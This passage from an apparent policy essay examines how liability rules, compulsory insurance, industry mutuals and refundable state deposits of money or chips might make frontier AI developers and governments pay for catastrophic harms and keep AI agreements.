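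US law would have to change too. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. The Supreme Court has also said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. If the participants in the drug trial received $5 million, that limit would keep the punitive damages below $50 million, far short of $1.92 billion. Even if Weil's scheme worked perfectly as a deterrent, it wouldn't reserve money for the catastrophe itself, so victims would still be $6 billion short.

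The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for US states in July 2026. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above any of several thresholds, including 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people or $1 billion of property damage. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that its model had acted autonomously, or use contracts to make its customers pay.

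Under the bill, every frontier developer that contributed to the harmful model would be liable for the full amount. If the developer with $4 billion had adapted a model published by a much richer company, victims could collect the missing $6 billion from that company. The richer company could then seek a contribution from the smaller one, but it would bear the loss if the smaller one had nothing left. The richer company therefore has a reason to consider, before publishing a model, who might adapt it. If the smaller developer had trained the model alone, nobody else would owe the $6 billion. The bill does not require insurance, a bond or a compensation fund, and it exempts passive investors.

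For published model weights, the bill covers foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurs within five years of release. A similar rule could set an end date for a bond on an open model, which would otherwise have none. But victims would have six years after discovering an injury to sue, so the custodian would have to hold some money well beyond the fifth year.

Friedman would make the rival developers pay the $6 billion. He modeled his scheme on the funds that US states use to protect policyholders when an insurer fails. Rivals would normally pay only after the responsible developer had exhausted its own money, which preserves that developer's incentive to be careful. Friedman also considers exceptions for a developer whose collapse would be dangerous, for instance because a less careful company might acquire its staff and technology. The rivals could then lend it the money and require repayment.

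However, the formula for dividing the bill could undermine the scheme. Friedman suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from inputs such as computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so the formula would have the same weakness as the old nuclear indemnity fee, which was lower for smaller plants but not for safer ones. The formula would have to include audit results to reward safety effort directly. Friedman also accepts that the scheme depends on courts finding developers liable, because rivals have no reason to worry about claims that always fail.

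Trout proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that frontier developers bear strict and exclusive liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have caused one. Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, which avoids a dispute over whether its customers or suppliers were also at fault. The law would cap this liability and require developers to insure it. If the cap were $10 billion, the insurer would cover all the damage in the example. Victims would depend on the government for any damage above the cap. Trout bases the design on the US law for nuclear power.

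### What the nuclear scheme pays for

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities were reluctant to build reactors because a severe accident could bankrupt them and insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The Act limited the industry's liability and promised up to $500 million of public money on top of the insurance. In 1975, Congress began to replace the public money with retrospective premiums, which the operators of all large reactors must pay after an accident anywhere in the country.

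Under the Price-Anderson Act, each large US nuclear plant must now buy $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors can owe retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million per reactor, however well they run their own plants. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and premiums provide roughly $15.5 billion, or a little over $16 billion with a possible 5% surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that under the existing rules, but the act commits Congress to do whatever it considers necessary to compensate victims, which could include charging the industry again.

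Nobody has had to pay a retrospective premium so far. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. If the second layer were needed, an owner would pay at most about $25 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

Shared exposure gives owners a reason to watch one another, and the nuclear industry has an unusually strong system of mutual monitoring. Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants rate against others, and an insurer owned by the utilities considers the ratings when pricing cover for damage to their own plants.

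But the retrospective premiums probably don't explain this. Congress created them four years before INPO, and utilities acted only after Three Mile Island had threatened the whole industry. The premiums are also a weak motive. If bad management at one plant raised its yearly chance of a major accident by one in 10,000, the owner of each other reactor would expect to pay an extra $15,800 a year, which would barely cover an inspection team's travel expenses. Fear that regulators or the public would close every plant was probably a much stronger motive.

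The premiums might work better in AI because fewer companies would share the bill. In the earlier example of Friedman's scheme, each of four rivals saved $7.5 million a year when the fifth halved its risk, which is enough to pay for serious inspections. But AI developers compete for customers and staff much more directly than most nuclear utilities. They would have to let rivals inspect models and methods they regard as trade secrets, or hire an outside organisation to do it. Friedman suggests an exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety practices without risking prosecution. Regulators would need to make sure the developers didn't also agree to delay products or exclude newcomers.

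Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because reactor owners don't pay for insurance against the worst accidents. In 2016, Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion, more than ten times the American limit. The size of the subsidy depends mainly on how likely such an accident is. At one chance in a million per reactor each year, the $174 billion above the cap has an expected cost of $174,000 a year, and at one in 100,000 the cost is $1.74 million. Published estimates vary even more widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the subsidy at about $22 million per reactor per year in 1990, while the US Congressional Budget Office estimated $600,000 in 2008.

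The cap doesn't necessarily leave victims worse off, though. A utility worth $5 billion could not have paid $190 billion, and victims can collect about three times as much from the pool as they could have from that utility alone. The cap is a concession only to companies that could have paid more.

That difference matters for Trout's proposal because AI developers vary so much in wealth. Suppose the law capped liability at $20 billion and required developers to insure the full amount, and insurers could observe how careful each developer was. Safety work that cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.5% would save any developer $100 million in premiums. Without the law, the same work would save only $20 million for a developer with $4 billion, but as much as $500 million for one that could pay the full $100 billion. The law would therefore strengthen the poorer developer's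 incentive and weaken the richer one's. A regulator could avoid weakening the richer developer's incentive by requiring $20 billion of insurance without capping liability.

### Whether insurers make developers safer

Compulsory insurance reduces harm only if insurers do more to prevent it than their coverage does to increase it through moral hazard. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls this overall reduction a "net regulatory effect". An insurer can counteract moral hazard by leaving the insured company to pay part of each loss, charging less for safer practices, monitoring the company's behaviour or refusing to cover the company. It can also fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation.

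Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and spread better technology, while others have set premiums too low to win customers, or encouraged companies to tick boxes and hide information that might help someone sue them. In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff drew a sceptical lesson for AI from cyber insurance. An insurer has little reason to pay for safety research that benefits its competitors equally, and it may lose business if it inspects customers more strictly than its competitors do.

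Trout argues that insurers can do the most good where accidents are catastrophic and harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Customers can put pressure on a developer by leaving if its product often fails, but other victims can't. Young companies may also be too optimistic about disasters they have never experienced. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that covers all the major developers. Trout would also forbid "pure captives", insurance companies that a developer owns and uses only for itself, because they bring in neither outside money nor an outside check. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

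In April 2025 comments on a draft report for California, Weil and Arnold pointed out that insurance improves incentives only if developers expect to be liable. Suppose a developer causes $1 billion of harm to bystanders, but a gap in the law means it owes them only $100 million. An insurer needs to charge only for the $100 million and has no reason to demand precautions against the rest. Making insurance compulsory doesn't close the gap. Trout largely agrees, since he would combine the insurance requirement with clear liability that doesn't depend on fault.

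According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of insurers' exposure to AI is "silent", meaning that older policies cover AI losses without mentioning or pricing them. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, treats this retreat as a problem for companies that want to use AI. The retreat could also weaken safety incentives, because a company that can't buy cover has no insurer inspecting its work.

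Insurers usually offer a little cover for a new risk and expand it as they collect claims data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that this probably won't work for AI, because the systems change faster than the data arrive. It recommends that insurers share incident records and base prices partly on tests of each system, much as some cyber insurers use simulated attacks. It also warns that three suppliers provide the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

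For the largest risks, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, perhaps with a government guarantee. The members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would, and each would lose money if the mutual covered a careless rival too cheaply. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, points to large American law firms, which compete but jointly own insurers that cover their professional mistakes. Unlike frontier developers, law firms have many small claims to learn from, and there are enough firms to share the cost of a large one.

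An AI mutual would have perhaps five members. If each paid $100 million a year, the mutual would need 20 years to collect $10 billion, even without any claims. The members could instead promise to pay retrospective premiums of $2 billion each after a catastrophe, as reactor owners do on a smaller scale, but the developer that caused it might be bankrupt. The other four would then have to pay $2.5 billion each, possibly while their own customers were leaving. A surety or a government guarantee could secure those promises, and its price should depend on each member's finances and safety record.

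## Could states secure an AI agreement with deposits?

Domestic bonds and insurance work because a court can make a company pay, but no court can reliably make a state pay. If the United States and China agreed to restrict the training of the most capable AI models and one broke the agreement, the other could protest or retaliate, but it couldn't collect a fine.

Environmental treaties usually set commitments first and leave enforcement until later, with soft penalties or none, according to Victor's *Enforcing International Law*. States can also withdraw, as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 2011, when its government estimated that compliance would cost about C$14 billion. The Loop's *Not just carrots and sticks* describes how Japan left the International Whaling Commission after a diplomatic backlash and resumed commercial whaling.

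A deposit removes the need to collect a penalty after a breach, because each state hands over the money before it has a reason to cheat. According to McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, enforcement between sovereign states requires a penalty large enough to deter a breach and a belief among states that somebody will impose it. Paying in advance mainly strengthens that belief.

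### How large the deposit must be

The best-known design comes from *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009). It is meant for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped pay for them. States first decide whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, each state then chooses whether to make its agreed contribution, and gets its deposit back only if it does. If any state doesn't pay the deposit, the institution refunds the others and the agreement doesn't take effect.

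Let *c* be a state's agreed contribution, *a* what each unit of it costs that state, and *b* what the state gains from each unit that anyone contributes. A state that contributes nothing saves *ac* but loses *bc* of benefit. The deposit *d* must be larger than the difference:

*d* > (*a* − *b*) × *c*.

Suppose five states each agree to spend $10 billion on a joint project, and every dollar spent is worth 40 cents to each of them. The deposit must be more than (1 − 0.4) × $10 billion = $6 billion. The table shows what one state gains if the other four contribute, in billions of dollars.

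| What the state does | Benefit | Spending | Deposit lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributes | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Contributes nothing, with no deposit | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Contributes nothing, with a $5 billion deposit | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Contributes nothing, with a $7 billion deposit | 16 | 0 | 7 | 9 |

A $5 billion deposit here leaves the states worse off than no deposit would. Each state still does better by contributing nothing, and if all five do so, each loses its $5 billion and gains nothing. With a $7 billion deposit, contributing is each state's best choice whatever the others do.

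An earlier version of the paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007), suggests the World Bank as the holder of the deposits. The holder would need little power, since it only has to refuse to return forfeited money, and each state could be required to prove that it had contributed. But a state must be able to afford the deposit and the contribution at the same time, a total of $17 billion in the example. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting a large goal into yearly steps so that states can reuse the same deposit each year, although a state could then refuse to renew.

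Another option is to build up one deposit over the life of the agreement, as Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) propose in *Refundable Deposits*. Suppose the five states repeat their project every year for ten years, and all cooperation ends if anyone cheats. In the early years, a state that cheated would gain $6 billion but lose $10 billion in each later year. In the tenth year no future cooperation is left to lose, so by then each state must have at least $6 billion on deposit. If deposits earn no interest and states discount the future at 5% a year, depositing all $6 billion at the start costs a state about $2.1 billion in today's money. Depositing it in nine equal yearly instalments costs about $1.1 billion. For international agreements, however, where early withdrawal is the main danger, the paper recommends paying more at the start.

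### Why every state has to join

Gerber and Wichardt's rule that every state must pay removes the gain from staying out. If four states went ahead without the fifth, the fifth would gain $16 billion from their spending, compared with $10 billion if it joined. Under the rule, it would gain nothing by staying out, because its refusal would end the scheme. The scheme can still fail if states expect it to, because a state that expects another to refuse has no reason to pay.

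Gersbach, Hummel and Winkler (2021), in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*, object that states wouldn't carry out the threat to abandon the scheme. In the example, four states would gain $6 billion each if they went ahead anyway and nothing if they abandoned it. Gersbach and colleagues cite the Paris Agreement on climate change, which almost all other members kept to after the United States announced its withdrawal.

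If each state expects the others to keep contributing after it leaves, the scheme could shrink to three members. It would stop there because two contributors would lose $2 billion each, so each of the three knows that the others would stop contributing if it left. The three members would gain $2 billion each, while the two states outside the scheme would gain $12 billion each without paying anything.

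The club that Gersbach and colleagues propose doesn't need every country to join. Members pay into a fund at the start, and each year it refunds part of the money in proportion to each member's emissions cuts. A country that falls slightly short loses only part of its refund. In a numerical illustration with the world divided into 12 regions, keeping them all in the club takes an initial fund of $2.64 trillion. The paper gives this as 0.326% of world GDP, which seems to refer to a decade's output, since the fund is about 3.3% of one year's. Even then, the regions stay only if the target is modest. Warming reaches about 2.4°C, compared with 3.1°C without the club and 1.7°C to 1.8°C in the model's ideal outcome.

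### Laboratory tests

Experiments support the emphasis on full participation. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit, then chose how much to contribute. Members who kept their promises got their deposits back. Groups achieved nearly all the possible gains from cooperation when the agreement required everyone to join. Deposits were far less effective, and sometimes made things worse, when only some players had to join.

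McEvoy (2008) found a similar pattern in coalitions whose members could break their promises and had to pay for enforcement themselves. These coalitions provided less of the public good, partly because many members cheated and partly because a coalition needed more members to justify the cost of enforcement. Provision rose significantly when everyone had to join. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reports that punishing members who break their promises doesn't improve compliance unless players also face a penalty for staying out.

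In these games, an experimenter can hold the money and see every contribution, so players don't have to worry that the holder favours a rival or that other players are hiding what they did. Rival governments making an agreement would have to worry about both.

### What happened when states' money was at stake

The European Union wrote deposits into its budget rules in 1997. A euro country that ran a deficit above 3% of GDP and failed to correct it would have to make a deposit that earned no interest. The deposit was 0.2% of GDP plus a tenth of the amount by which the deficit exceeded 3%, up to 0.5% of GDP in total. A country with a 4% deficit would have owed 0.3% of GDP. If the deficit was still excessive after two years, the deposit would normally become a fine.

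France and Germany were both over the deficit limit in 2003. When the European Commission recommended moving them closer to sanctions, the other finance ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's top court annulled that decision in 2004, but neither country had to make a deposit. After the euro debt crisis, the EU made sanctions harder to block. From 2011, some took effect unless a qualified majority of countries voted against them. In 2016, the EU found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits. Spain could have been fined about €2 billion, but the Commission recommended fines of zero for both countries, and the ministers agreed.

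No country appears ever to have made a deposit under these rules. They are a poor test of Gerber and Wichardt's design, because the EU would have demanded the money only after a country had broken the rules. Ministers also had to vote on whether to take it, and they knew their own countries might later face the same demand.

The EU has done better when it already controlled the money. Poland refused to pay fines of up to €1 million a day in a dispute over its judges, so the Commission deducted hundreds of millions of euros from the EU funds due to Poland.

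The United States and Iran used escrow in 1981, when they had no diplomatic relations. To end the hostage crisis, the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account that Algeria's central bank controlled at the Bank of England. Algeria released the money after confirming that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Another $1 billion of Iranian money went into a security account in the Netherlands to pay American claims approved by a tribunal in The Hague. Iran promised to top up this account whenever it fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in 1992, and in 2000 the tribunal found that it had broken its promise. Only the money already in the account was therefore good security for the claims.

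### Who could hold American and Chinese deposits

Nobody seems to have published a detailed deposit scheme for an AI agreement between states, so applying the idea to AI means extrapolating from climate treaties and cases like Iran's.

The threat to return the deposits and abandon the agreement might work better for AI than for the climate. If either the United States or China stayed out, the other would have little reason to slow down alone, so the threat would be credible in a way that it isn't with almost 200 countries. But companies elsewhere could catch up while the two leading countries held back, so the agreement would eventually need more members.

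Finding an institution to hold the deposits would be harder. In Salizzoni and colleagues' scheme, the holder has to observe what the parties do, keep the money safe and follow a refund rule fixed in advance. China would probably reject the World Bank, since the United States is its largest shareholder and by custom chooses its president. The Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which holds money for central banks, is a more plausible choice because the American and Chinese central banks are both members.

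Either government might still fear that the holder would keep its money for a reason unrelated to the agreement. In 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine. In 2023, the United States let $6 billion of Iranian money move to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. After Hamas attacked Israel the following month, US officials said they had agreed with Qatar to block Iran's access to the money. China would have to consider whether its deposit could be frozen in a crisis over Taiwan. Splitting each deposit among custodians in several countries would limit the loss, and gold would be harder to freeze than dollars, which usually pass through American banks.

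### Which breaches could forfeit the money

Compliance would be much harder to prove under an agreement to slow AI development than in Gerber and Wichardt's model, because states would have to show that they hadn't done something, rather than that they had. China could show inspectors that the chips in a declared data centre had done only permitted work, but it couldn't prove that it had no undeclared data centre. Incidents would also be a poor trigger for forfeiting deposits, because some in 2026 took a long time to come to light even without a government trying to hide them.

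The deposit should therefore depend on actions that inspectors can see, such as registering large data centres and admitting inspectors within a set number of days. A government with a secret project might still refuse an inspection and forfeit its money, but the other side would know within days that something was wrong and could respond before the project was finished.

### Would any sum be large enough?

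A deposit against secret training would have to be very large. Suppose a government thinks that cheating would add ten percentage points to its chance of gaining a lead worth $5 trillion. Cheating then has an expected gain of $500 billion. If inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, and the government keeps its gains even when caught, the deposit must be at least $1 trillion to deter cheating. At the EU's basic rate of 0.2% of GDP, the American deposit would be about $60 billion and the Chinese one about $40 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, a $60 billion deposit deters cheating only if the expected gain is below $30 billion.

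Larger deposits also make inspectors' mistakes more expensive. If inspectors had a 2% yearly chance of wrongly finding a breach, an honest government with $1 trillion on deposit would expect to lose $20 billion a year. A government that believed its survival depended on leading in AI might not care about losing the money.

Deposits are more realistic for the inspection duties. A government that is keeping the agreement gains little by refusing inspectors, apart from protecting commercial and military secrets, so a deposit of $10 billion or $20 billion might be enough to persuade it to admit them. States should pay most of the deposit at the start, because a technical breakthrough could make leaving the agreement attractive at any time.

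### Chips or access in place of cash

States could also deposit AI chips. Each government could place some of its best chips in a neutral country, where they would do approved work under supervision. A government that broke the agreement would lose computing power it needed to get ahead. That loss would matter even to a government that could easily afford to lose a cash deposit, and it would matter more as the race intensified.

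However, chips lose value quickly. If their value fell by 30% a year, a $50 billion deposit would be worth about $17 billion after three years. Governments would have to promise to keep adding new chips, and Iran's security account shows how such a promise can fail. The host country might also seize the chips or copy what was running on them. After a breach, the custodian should disable the chips instead of giving them to the other side, which would otherwise profit from alleging a breach. The deposit would also do little to restrain a country that kept most of its chips at home.

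Access to foreign chips or cloud computing is a different kind of stake. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) examine a similar link between trade and climate cooperation. They begin by observing that free riding threatens trade cooperation less than it threatens the supply of a global public good, because a country that restricts trade with a partner usually loses some trade in return.

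For AI, the United States could promise to keep selling China advanced chips as long as inspectors found no breach. If they found one, the United States could stop the sales without having to collect anything from China. But it could also stop them over an unrelated trade dispute, and China would then have less reason to comply. American chipmakers would lobby against stopping sales because they would lose revenue. China would also have less to lose as its own chips improved, and the chips it had already bought would keep working unless they needed regular licence renewals.
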